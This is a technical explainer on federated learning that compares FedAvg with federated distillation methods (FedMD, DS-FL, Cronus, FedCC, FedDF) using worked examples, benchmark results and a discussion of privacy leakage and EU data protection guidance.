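# Knowledge distillation and split learning: building a shared model from data that stays local

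## Training one model on data that cannot be pooled

Federated learning lets several parties, such as hospitals, banks or phone owners, train one machine-learning model without first copying their data to one place. Each party keeps its own records and sends a result computed from them to a coordinating machine, which combines the results and sends something useful back. In the standard method, FedAvg, the parties send model parameters. In two other families of methods, federated distillation and split learning, they send something else.

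Suppose four hospitals each hold a few hundred scans of a rare tumour. None has enough to train a reliable classifier alone, and confidentiality rules stop them from merging their archives. *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection agency, describes a brain-tumour project in this position. The disease and the preparation of tissue varied so much that no single site held enough data, and the participants trained a model together without moving their data.

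Each hospital here is a client, the coordinating machine is the server, and together they train a global model meant to work well on all the clients' data combined. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, distinguishes "cross-silo" projects, which involve between two and about a hundred institutions, from "cross-device" projects, whose clients are thousands to billions of phones or sensors with little data each and unreliable connections.

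### The federated objective and FedAvg

Let client k hold nₖ examples, and let n be the total over all K clients. Write w for the model's parameters and Fₖ(w) for the model's average error, or loss, on client k's examples. The clients jointly try to minimise

F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w).

If four hospitals hold 100, 200, 300 and 400 scans, their average losses are weighted by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The weighted sum equals the average loss over all 1,000 scans, so the objective is the same as in pooled training, though the training procedure differs.

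McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the route that became standard, federated averaging or FedAvg. It runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters to reduce the loss on one small batch of examples at a time. It makes E passes over its data in batches of size B.
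3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages them, parameter by parameter, weighting each client by its number of examples. The average is the next global model.

If every client takes just one step on all its data per round, the procedure is ordinary gradient descent on F. McMahan and colleagues wanted clients to take more steps between messages, because they expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, while the burden of local computation would be negligible by comparison. In one test, they spread the MNIST set of handwritten digits over 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The one-step version needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg, with five local passes in batches of ten, needed 20.

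Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a good model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When the two had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the averaged model performed better than either. FedAvg therefore starts every round from a common model.

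### Where FedAvg runs into trouble

Freire and colleagues name three persistent difficulties. One is the amount of data sent. The larger MNIST network had 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 MB at four bytes each, and every participating client downloads and uploads that much in every round. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 4 GB each way. Another is that averaging parameter by parameter only works if all clients run the same architecture, so a hospital with one old graphics card and a hospital with a computing cluster must use a network that both can train.

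Heterogeneous data is the most studied difficulty. A cancer centre and a general hospital see different mixes of diagnoses, their scanners produce different-looking images, and one may hold ten times as many scans as the other. Statisticians call such data non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one distribution. The MNIST test above took 20 rounds with shuffled digits. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two digits each, the same setting took 229 rounds, against 483 for the one-step version. Local work still reduced the number of rounds, but by a factor of two rather than 31.

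Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* that few public datasets come from real federations. Experimenters therefore usually divide an ordinary dataset unevenly among simulated clients. The most common method draws each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A single number, α, sets how unequal the mixes are. With ten classes and 500 images per client, a client at α = 10 typically holds between 35 and 65 images of each class. At α = 1, its most common class averages about 146 images and its rarest about five. At α = 0.1, one or two classes supply most of the 500 images, and about half the classes have almost no images or none at all.

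These figures assume that α applies to each class separately, as in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026). *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) instead divides α among the classes, so with ten classes each gets α/10, and the same α produces a much more uneven split. One measure of the difference is how often two images drawn at random from one client belong to the same class, which is 10% of the time for a perfectly even mix.

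| α | α applied to each of ten classes | α spread over the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 92% |

Accuracies "at α = 0.1" from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention.

Hsu and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when clients hold skewed data, using 100 clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on the pooled images gave 86.0% accuracy, while FedAvg reached 30.1% in the most skewed settings. They then changed only the server's step, so that it applied a running accumulation of past updates instead of the latest average alone, and accuracy in those settings rose to 76.9%. Since the clients' data had not changed, much of the loss came from how the server combined the updates.

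The usual explanation for such losses is client drift, in which each client trains towards the solution that suits its own data, and the average of those solutions may not suit any of them. For example, two clients with equal amounts of data might train a model with a single parameter w. Client A's loss is ½w², lowest at w = 0. Client B's is ½·9(w − 1)², lowest at w = 1 and nine times as sharply curved. The federated objective is lowest at w = 0.9. If both clients take one small step per round, the averaged model approaches 0.9. If both train until they can improve no further, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. Every later round gives 0.5 again, where the loss is nearly three times the minimum. Local training saves communication but causes drift, so the choice of E is a compromise. McMahan and colleagues found that very long local training made FedAvg stall or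 diverge on a text-prediction task.

### Knowledge distillation

Averaging parameters is one way to combine what several models have learned. Knowledge distillation uses their outputs instead. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

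A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. Hinton and colleagues observed that the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. A model is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. At T = 1 such differences are often too small to affect training. If the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 4.55, 1.39 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At T = 3 they become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, the softened values that *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives for a three-class case, and the student can learn from the ranking of the wrong answers. These probabilities are called soft labels, in contrast to the hard label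 "BMW".

The student trains on a weighted sum of two terms:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q) + λ · T² · KL(pᵀ ‖ qᵀ).

CE is the cross-entropy between the true label y and the student's ordinary probabilities q, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the right class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities qᵀ are from the teacher's, pᵀ, and is zero when they match. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Softening scales the gradients of the second term by about 1/T², so multiplying that term by T² keeps the balance roughly the same when the temperature changes.

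Suppose the student's logits for the BMW are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the student gives BMW a probability of 0.67, so the cross-entropy is 0.41. At T = 3 its probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Their divergence from the teacher's is 0.073, and multiplying by T² = 9 gives 0.66. With a weight of λ = 0.9 on the soft labels, the loss is 0.63. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the soft labels.

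In experiments on MNIST by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels (the probabilities it assigned to each class). The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias for that digit, a constant added to the class's score. Everything it had learned about 3s came from the large network's probabilities on other digits. This could help clients whose data lacks whole classes, but it also means that predictions on harmless inputs can reveal a good deal about data that nobody has shared.

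### What leaves the client

In federated distillation, clients send the server their models' predictions, usually on a shared, non-private set of inputs called the proxy dataset. The server merges these predictions into targets that other models are trained to match. FedMD, an early system, used a public dataset. Because clients send predictions instead of parameters, their models can have different architectures, and the size of a message depends on the number of proxy inputs and classes.

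In split learning, the client computes the first layers of a network, up to the cut layer, and sends that layer's outputs to a server that computes the rest. The server returns the gradient at the cut layer, which the client needs to update its own layers.

| Method | What leaves the client |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | The records and their labels |
| FedAvg | Model parameters after local training, once per round |
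| Federated distillation | Logits or soft labels, usually on proxy inputs; in some systems parameters as well |
| Split learning | The cut layer's outputs (smashed data) for every batch; in the simplest version, the labels as well |

With 5,000 proxy images and ten classes, a client in federated distillation sends a fixed 50,000 numbers, compared with 1.66 million for the MNIST network above. In split learning, traffic grows with the number of examples and passes.

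### Local data and private information

All the methods in the table except pooled training keep raw data local, but whether private information stays private depends on what somebody can work out from the messages and the finished model. McMahan and colleagues gave an early example in a footnote. If a model's input is a list of the words that occur in a text, and a phone sends the gradient of its loss, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner typed. McMahan and colleagues also argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. This is true, but an update can still contain nearly all of that information.

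How much private information leaks depends on the attacker. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to infer private facts from what it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for example by sending clients altered parameters that make their replies more revealing. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), guidance on a UK government blog, asks organisations to assess both attackers who observe gradients, changes over time or a single client's update, and attackers who manipulate the model. Other clients and anyone who can query the final model may also be attackers.

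What they can learn falls into three main kinds.

In a label distribution attack, the attacker learns what share of a client's records belongs to each class, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a given diagnosis. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) deals with this leak. When a client computes one gradient over all its data, the entry for a class's bias equals the average probability that the model gives to the class minus the share of the client's examples in it. An untrained ten-class model gives each class a probability of about 0.10, so an entry of −0.50 means that about 60% of the client's examples belong to that class. The estimate gets rougher after many local steps.

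In a **membership** attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This can work because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. If every patient in the dataset has the same disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

In a **reconstruction** attack, the attacker recovers an approximation of the inputs, such as a recognisable scan. The EDPS considers this complicated and expects it to succeed for only a fraction of the training data, depending on the set-up.

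Heterogeneous data can make matters worse. Jimenez and colleagues list easier inference about individual clients among its effects, alongside slower and less accurate training.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn about one record. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as computing an update and adding noise to it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

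Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, whatever an attacker sees would have been almost as likely without any one record. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker starts out thinking it 50% likely that a patient is in the data. The output can raise that to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and 99.97% at ε = 8, which is hardly a limit. Privacy losses also add up over repeated releases. By the simplest accounting, ten releases at ε = 0.5 guarantee only ε = 5, and federated training may involve hundreds of rounds. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, since protecting a single scan is weaker than protecting a patient with twenty scans or a whole hospital.

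### Whether an exchanged update is personal data

European data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so it matters whether a model update counts as anonymous. The EDPS advises against assuming that either the messages clients exchange or the finished model is anonymous. The organisation responsible has to check, for each system, whether information about a person in the training data can be extracted from the messages. The EDPS adds that the answer will not always be evident and that in most cases reconstruction may not be possible. If it is possible, the organisation needs safeguards from the start.

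The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, give more detail on how to decide. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. An update might therefore be anonymous for a server that cannot trace it to anyone. But if the server only processes the data on the hospitals' behalf, any data that is personal for the hospitals is also personal for the server.

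To judge whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests comparing what one can infer with and without that person's record. Differential privacy bounds much the same difference. The EDPB does not treat a contract that forbids the server to attack the updates as a legal prohibition, and accepts it only as a complement to technical measures.

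## FedMD: sharing predictions on a public dataset

Clients that exchange predictions instead of parameters need to make those predictions comparable. One hospital's prediction for its own patient's scan is of little use to another hospital that does not have the scan. Early systems either averaged outputs class by class or had every client run its model on the same public inputs.

### Averaging outputs by class

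*Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposed "federated distillation", which uses no public dataset. Each client averages the soft labels its model produces for its own images of each class, giving one vector for cats, one for dogs and so on, and sends these averages to the server. The server returns to each client the mean of the other clients' vectors for each class. When a client then trains on a dog photograph, it fits both the label "dog" and the other clients' average output for dogs.

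In federated distillation with ten digits, a client sends 100 numbers per round (ten vectors of ten), while FedAvg would send all 1,199,648 parameters of the network that Jeong and colleagues used. They gave each of ten clients 2,000 MNIST images, then cut three of the digits down to five images each. Federated distillation reached 75.2% accuracy and FedAvg 90.6%. Jeong and colleagues raised federated distillation to 86.4% by having clients upload a few real images of their scarce digits, which the server used to train an image generator for all clients, but this meant that some raw data no longer stayed local.

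When the classes are more unevenly split, clients learn almost nothing new from each other under this scheme. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020) explain in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* that a client with only one or two classes soon fits its few examples so closely that its average output for "dog" is nearly 100% dog. That output contains no more information than the label, which every client with a dog photograph already has. In their test with 100 clients, most of them holding two digits, the scheme reached 19.6% accuracy on MNIST, while a single client training alone reached 19.4%.

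### How FedMD works

In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), participants share their models' predictions on a public dataset. Li and Wang intended the method for hospitals and companies that design their own models and may not want to reveal them, so the server sees only the models' outputs. The models can differ in every respect except the list of classes they score.

Before any collaboration, each client trains its model to convergence on the public dataset, which has labels, and then on its own private data. This gives every client the best model it can build alone. The clients then repeat five steps:

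1. **Communicate.** Each client runs its model on public samples and sends the class scores to the server. In the experiments the server picked 5,000 samples at random for each round.
2. **Aggregate.** The server averages the scores of the m clients for each sample x, giving the consensus f̃(x) = (1/m) Σₖ fₖ(x).
3. **Distribute.** Each client downloads the consensus.
4. **Digest.** Each client trains its model to match the consensus on the public samples. This is knowledge distillation, with the whole group as the teacher.
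5. **Revisit.** Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data.

The last two steps have opposing effects. Digesting moves a model towards the group's predictions, and revisiting moves it back towards the client's own records. Li and Wang saw models get worse for a round or two before recovering, and they made training steadier by using fewer passes in the revisit step and larger batches in the digest step.

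### The experiments

Li and Wang gave each of ten clients a different convolutional network. The networks had two to four layers and varying numbers of filters. In one experiment, the public data were MNIST digits and the private data came from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. In the other, the public data were CIFAR-10 photographs and the private data came from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 narrower classes.

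In the easier CIFAR task, each client's private dataset held only 18 images, three from each of six classes. In the harder one, clients had to sort images into six superclasses, broad groups that each covered five narrower classes. A client had only 20 training images per superclass, all from one of the narrower classes, but its test images came from all five. In Li and Wang's example, a client whose images of large carnivores all show wolves must recognise that a lion belongs in the same superclass. It can learn about lions only from other clients' scores on CIFAR-10 photographs, none of which shows a lion. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's small network learned to recognise 3s in the same indirect way.

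Collaboration raised the models' accuracy by 20% on average over what each had reached alone, usually to within a few percent of the same model trained on all ten clients' pooled private data. The ten models trained on pooled data scored only 47.8% to 59.1% on the superclass task, where guessing among six groups would give about 17%, and 77.8% to 84.7% on the easier task.

When Li and Wang added much weaker models, such as networks with two fully connected layers, and gave their scores the same weight as the others', the consensus got worse for all participants. Giving the weaker models less weight helped, and in the CIFAR experiments they slightly reduced the weight of the two weakest networks.

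FedMD ends with ten improved models and no global model. This suits hospitals that want to keep their own systems. A clinic that joins afterwards with no data of its own gets no finished model, but it could train one on the public samples if the server shared the consensus. The accuracy reported for FedMD therefore describes the clients' separate models, not one shared model as in FedAvg.

### The size of the messages

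With ten classes, the scores that a FedMD client sends in each round take up 200 kB. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, which take up about 45 MB, more than 200 times as much. The advantage shrinks as classes are added, because the scores take up 2 MB with 100 classes and 20 MB with 1,000. For the MNIST network of 1.66 million parameters that McMahan and colleagues used, the scores would take up more space than the parameters beyond about 330 classes.

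Itahara and colleagues measured the traffic in their system, DS-FL, which resembles FedMD but needs no labels on the public data. With 100 clients and 1,000 public images per round, DS-FL transferred 4.0 MB per round on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. FedAvg transferred 236.1 MB per round on MNIST and 1.1 GB on Fashion-MNIST, for which they used a larger network. To reach 95% accuracy on MNIST, FedAvg needed 5.67 GB in total. DS-FL needed 0.14 GB, including 63 MB to send 20,000 public images to the clients at the start.

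In exchange for this saving, clients must do more computing, because they train on public samples as well as their own. Mora, Tenison and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, cite one system whose clients distil from 80,000 public data points before local training. They recommend such methods more for institutions than for phones.

### Why the average can be wrong

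Averaging scores works well when clients make different mistakes about classes they have all trained on. With heterogeneous data, some clients have no examples of a class, but their models must still divide 100% of the probability among all the classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the public image shows a truck. Client A has no trucks in its data, and client B has many.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
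|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Client B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.065 | 0.525 | 0.41 |
| Average of the logits, turned into probabilities | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

The averaged prediction labels the truck a dog. Client A is more confident in its wrong answer than client B is in its right one, because nothing in A's training penalised it for being confidently wrong about trucks. In the digest step, client B then trains towards the wrong answer and loses some of what it had learned. FedMD averages raw logits, and Li and Wang expected little difference between this and averaging probabilities. Here, averaging logits makes the error worse because it gives more weight to client A's near-certainty that the image is not a truck.

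Weighting whole models by their strength, as Li and Wang did, does not solve this. Client A may have the group's best model for cats and dogs.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, measured this bias towards familiar classes. They trained a network on a subset of CIFAR-10 with too many cats and trucks, then ran it on 500 pictures of each class. For the horse pictures, it gave average probabilities of 0.57 to horse, 0.22 to cat and 0.07 to truck, ranking its two most common training classes just behind the right answer. A server can use this bias to estimate which classes a client holds.

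### Sharpening the consensus: DS-FL

Itahara and colleagues noticed that heterogeneous data also makes the averaged predictions nearly flat, because clients with different classes predict different answers. Entropy measures this flatness, from zero when all the probability is on one class to about 2.30 when it is spread evenly over ten. Early in training on skewed MNIST data, the averaged predictions had an entropy above 2.0, so clients could learn almost nothing from them.

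Their remedy, entropy reduction aggregation or ERA, passes the averaged probabilities through a softmax with a low temperature:

t̂ = softmax( (1/T) · (1/K) Σₖ tₖ ), with T = 0.1.

Here tₖ is client k's probability vector and K is the number of clients. ERA lowers the temperature to bring out the leading answer, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised it to bring out small differences between the wrong answers. The temperature has to be well below 1 because the inputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, not logits. At T = 0.5, even if every client were certain of the same class out of ten, that class would get only 45%. Itahara and colleagues found that training was slower than with plain averaging at T = 0.5, but faster at 0.1 and 0.01.

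ERA raises the score of whichever class leads the average, so it helps with the truck only when truck is already ahead. With only clients A and B, dog leads, and ERA raises its score from 52.5% to 75%. If a third client with the same scores as client B joins them, the average becomes 6% for cat, 40% for dog and 54% for truck, and ERA raises truck to 80%.

In Itahara and colleagues' experiments, ERA's benefit depended on the task. They gave each of 100 clients two blocks of images sorted by class. DS-FL, unlike FedMD, trains a model on the server from the merged predictions, and they measured that model's accuracy. With 20,000 public images, plain averaging reached 98.6% on MNIST, ERA 98.1% and FedAvg 98.7%. On the harder Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging reached 65.6%, ERA 78.7% and FedAvg 76.3%. ERA also needed much less traffic to reach a given accuracy on both datasets. The public images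 came from the same dataset as the private ones, which is about as favourable as public data can be.

### Filtering the votes: Cronus

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) also changed the averaging step, but to protect the model from malicious clients that send false updates. In FedAvg, a server has to compare vectors with millions of entries to spot such updates, and an attacker can do serious damage by shifting many entries slightly. A prediction vector has only one entry per class, so false predictions are much easier to detect.

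For each public sample, the Cronus server collects the clients' prediction vectors, computes their mean and finds the direction in which they vary most. It discards the vectors farthest from the mean along that direction, repeats the process and then averages the remaining vectors. In the experiments, the server made two passes, each removing a share of the vectors equal to half the assumed proportion of malicious clients. The clients then train on their private data and the newly labelled public samples together, instead of in FedMD's separate digest and revisit steps.

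Cronus's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 2% under the strongest attacks that Chang and colleagues tried, with 15 malicious clients and 16 honest ones. A single malicious client brought FedAvg close to random guessing. When all the clients were honest, Cronus was less accurate than FedAvg, reaching 80.1% on CIFAR-10 compared with 88.4%. Clients training alone reached 66.8%.

The filter was not designed for honest clients with different data, and it can make the prediction for the truck worse. Suppose four clients have no trucks in their data and answer like client A, while a fifth has trucks and answers like client B. The plain average is already wrong, at 75% dog and 18% truck. The fifth client's vector is farthest from the mean, so the filter removes it and the consensus becomes 90% dog. The filter's mathematical guarantee assumes that honest predictions are drawn from one distribution,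 and the error it allows grows with their spread, which is larger when clients have different data.

### Letting clients abstain

Later systems deal with the truck more directly, by letting client A skip it. In *Selective-FD*, the method in *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023), each client estimates how likely a public sample would be under its own data and sends no prediction if the estimate is close to zero. The method did nearly as well when clients sent only the most likely class, which would cut the message for each sample to a single number.

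*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra class, "unknown", to every client's model. After training on its private data, a client labels each public sample partly with its best guess and partly with "unknown", then trains on these labels too. The balance depends on how uncertain the model is about the sample, how many classes the client lacks, and how the model responds to a plain image of one colour, which reveals the classes it tends to predict when an image has no content. The server weights each client's prediction by the probability it gave to classes other than "unknown", then drops "unknown" from the result.

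For example, client A might now answer 0.03 for cat, 0.15 for dog, 0.02 for truck and 0.80 for unknown, while client B answers 0.05 for cat, 0.15 for dog, 0.75 for truck and 0.05 for unknown. Client A's prediction gets a weight of 17% and client B's gets 83%, and the consensus gives truck a probability of 76%.

Ye and colleagues tested the extreme case in which each client has images from only one of ten classes. FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while the other methods did little better than guessing. However, the test combined the predictions of all the clients' models, for which the clients send their models to the server after the last round. This partly gives up Li and Wang's goal of keeping the models private.

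### Accuracy under increasing skew

Shi and colleagues ran FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus under the same conditions. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients using a Dirichlet distribution and kept 10,000 more as the public dataset, from which the server drew 5,000 per round. Every client trained a ResNet-18. They then repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 images as the public data. The table shows test accuracy in percent, and the "Local" column gives the results for clients training alone.

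| Public images | α | Local | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.59 | 76.61 | 71.31 | 70.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 46.06 | 75.38 | 68.45 | 67.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 22.75 | 60.55 | 45.01 | 42.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 53.24 | 72.34 | 69.54 | 68.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 45.49 | 68.41 | 65.90 | 64.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 23.31 | 49.89 | 43.55 | 43.43 |

All three systems did much better than local training in every row. Moderate skew had little effect, with each system losing less than five points between α = 10 and α = 1. The losses were large at α = 0.1. With CIFAR-10 as the public data, FedMD fell from 76.61% to 60.55% and DS-FL from 71.31% to 45.01%. Clients training alone fell to 22.75%, about the score of a model that recognises only two of the ten classes.

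FedMD came first in every row, and also on the three other datasets that Shi and colleagues tried, even though it has neither ERA nor a filter. But only FedMD trains on the public labels before clients start exchanging predictions, so its lead does not mean that plain averaging is the better way to combine them. With CIFAR-10 as the public dataset, each client gets 10,000 labelled images of the same classes it is tested on, two and a half times the average private dataset. These images make up for classes missing from the client's own data. The local models evidently did not train on them, since their accuracy hardly changes with the public dataset. Part of the gap between 22.75% and 60.55% therefore comes from extra labelled data, not collaboration. Li and Wang had avoided this problem by measuring their gains from models that had already trained on the public data.

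The CIFAR-100 rows support this reading. CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so a client learns less about the test from its labels. At α = 0.1, FedMD lost 10.7 points when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10, and its lead over DS-FL shrank from 15.5 points to 6.3. DS-FL and Cronus, which do not use public labels, changed by less than four points in every case, and Cronus gained slightly at α = 0.1.

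The table has no column for FedAvg, and results from other comparisons with it are mixed. Mora and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind usually do worse than FedAvg but better than training alone, and Chang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Itahara and colleagues found DS-FL ahead of FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST and on news headlines (72.8% against 66.8%) but behind on film reviews (78.7% against 83.4%).

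### Finding a public dataset

CIFAR-100 is a mild test of mismatched public data, since both it and CIFAR-10 consist of small photographs of animals and everyday objects. Hospitals studying a rare disease may not find a public dataset that resembles their own data so closely. Freire and colleagues add that sharing a dataset may be legal in one country but break data-residency rules in another. Of the 51 studies in their review, 77% use proxy data that are at least partly generated, which avoids the search for a public dataset but raises the question of what data the generator was trained on.

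## FedDF and FedGen: distilling many client models into one

FedMD produces no global model, and FedAvg produces one that is less accurate when the clients' data differ. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedDF, short for federated distillation fusion, which keeps FedAvg's averaging step and adds knowledge distillation on the server to improve the averaged model.

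### How FedDF works

FedDF adds two steps to each round of FedAvg. Once the server has averaged the parameters that the clients uploaded, it continues as follows:

1. It runs all the uploaded models on a batch of unlabelled inputs and averages their logits for each input.
2. It adjusts the averaged model so that its predictions move closer to those of the group.

The server repeats both steps with new batches, and the result is the next global model.

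The uploaded models form an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions jointly. The ensemble is the teacher and the averaged model is the student. For a batch d of unlabelled inputs, the student's loss is

L(w) = KL( softmax( (1/|S|) Σₖ f(wₖ, d) ) ‖ softmax( f(w, d) ) ),

where S is the set of clients taking part, f(wₖ, d) gives the logits of client k's model and f(w, d) gives the student's. The loss of Hinton and colleagues also had a term for the true label. FedDF has none, because the inputs are unlabelled.

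The server could use the ensemble directly as the global model, and the ensemble would usually be slightly more accurate than the student. But the server would then have to store every uploaded model and run all of them for each prediction.

FedDF works better when the student starts from the averaged parameters. When Lin and colleagues started it from the previous round's global model instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 fell from 71.8% to 62.9%. The server's training algorithm mattered even more. FedDF reached 71.5% with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, but only 57.3% with plain stochastic gradient descent, below FedAvg's 62.4%.

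In FedDF, each client uploads its whole model, so the server receives everything it would under FedAvg and can try the same attacks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that uploaded models may have memorised training data and suggest adding differential privacy. The messages are also as large as FedAvg's, so FedDF saves communication only if it needs fewer rounds.

### Clients with different architectures

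Although the server sees the parameters, the clients do not all have to use the same network. The server keeps one global model for each architecture. It averages parameters only among clients that share that architecture, then trains each average to match the logits of all the uploaded models. A hospital with an old graphics card can therefore train a small network that also learns from the large networks of better-equipped hospitals.

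Lin and colleagues tested this with three image networks, ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ShuffleNetV2, spread evenly among the clients. FedDF was more accurate in every round than averaging only models with the same architecture. The distilled models were nearly as accurate as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but around six points less accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The unlabelled proxy images for the ImageNet test came from STL-10, which has far fewer classes. Lin and colleagues found that the gap between the distilled models and the ensemble widens when the private data have many more classes than the proxy dataset.

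### FedDF against FedAvg

In the main experiments, 20 clients held CIFAR-10 images, eight of them took part in each round, and the server used unlabelled CIFAR-100 images as the proxy dataset. Lin and colleagues describe their Dirichlet split as Hsu and colleagues do, with α divided among the classes, so α = 0.1 means severe skew here. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach a target accuracy.

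| Method | Local passes per round | Rounds to 80% (α = 1) | Rounds to 75% (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1 | 246 | 445 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 97 | 309 |
| FedAvg | 40 | 104 | 325 |
| FedAvg with accumulated updates | 40 | 78 | 224 |
| FedDF | 20 | 28 | 51 |
| FedDF | 40 | 20 | 39 |

At α = 0.1 with 40 local passes, FedDF needed about an eighth as many rounds as FedAvg, and so about an eighth of the traffic. It also needed far fewer rounds than Hsu and colleagues' method of accumulating server updates. Doubling the local passes from 20 to 40 improved FedDF but not FedAvg. Longer local training increases client drift, but an ensemble can benefit because models that differ make different mistakes.

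The difference in final accuracy is smaller. After 100 rounds at α = 0.1, FedDF reached 71.4% and FedAvg 62.2%. Part of this gap comes from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the training data. Each client estimates these statistics on its own data, and the average may suit no client. When Lin and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not depend on other examples in the batch, FedAvg reached 68.4%, three points below FedDF. On CIFAR-100 at the same α, FedDF reached 39.3% and FedAvg with group normalisation 36.7%.

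FedDF did almost as well with proxy images from a ready-made generator as with real ones, and it gave reasonable results with a proxy dataset about half the size of one client's private data. Accuracy dropped sharply when the server used random noise as the proxy.

Lin and colleagues gave the server labelled validation data, which a real federation may lack. They set aside 10% of the CIFAR training images, and the server stopped distilling when accuracy on them levelled off. In one experiment, with networks that had no normalisation layers, the server also used validation data to discard client models that did no better than random guessing. Without that filter, FedAvg ended at 7.5% accuracy; with it, FedAvg reached 78.3% and FedDF 80.4%. Hospitals would need some labelled scans on the server to do the same, or some other way of detecting useless models.

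### A bound on the ensemble's error

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical bound on the ensemble's error. It applies to a two-class problem in which K clients hold m examples each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(ensemble) ≤ L_D̂(h_D̂) + K · (4 + √log τ(2m)) / (δ √(2m)) + (1/K) Σₖ ( ½ d(Dₖ, D) + λₖ).

The left side is the ensemble's error on D, the distribution of all the clients' data combined. The terms on the right measure different sources of error:

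- **Pooled training error.** L_D̂(h_D̂) is the error that a model trained on everyone's pooled examples makes on those same examples.
- **Sampling error.** The second term reflects how far a finite sample can mislead. It shrinks as each client gets more examples, and grows with the flexibility of the models. τ(2m) measures that flexibility by counting the different ways in which the models can label 2m points.
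- **Difference between clients.** d(Dₖ, D) measures how far client k's distribution is from the combined one. Half of it is the largest gap that any pair of models can show between how often they disagree on the client's data and how often they disagree on the combined data.
- **Incompatibility.** λₖ is the lowest total error that any single model can achieve on the client's data and the combined data. It is small when one model can handle both.

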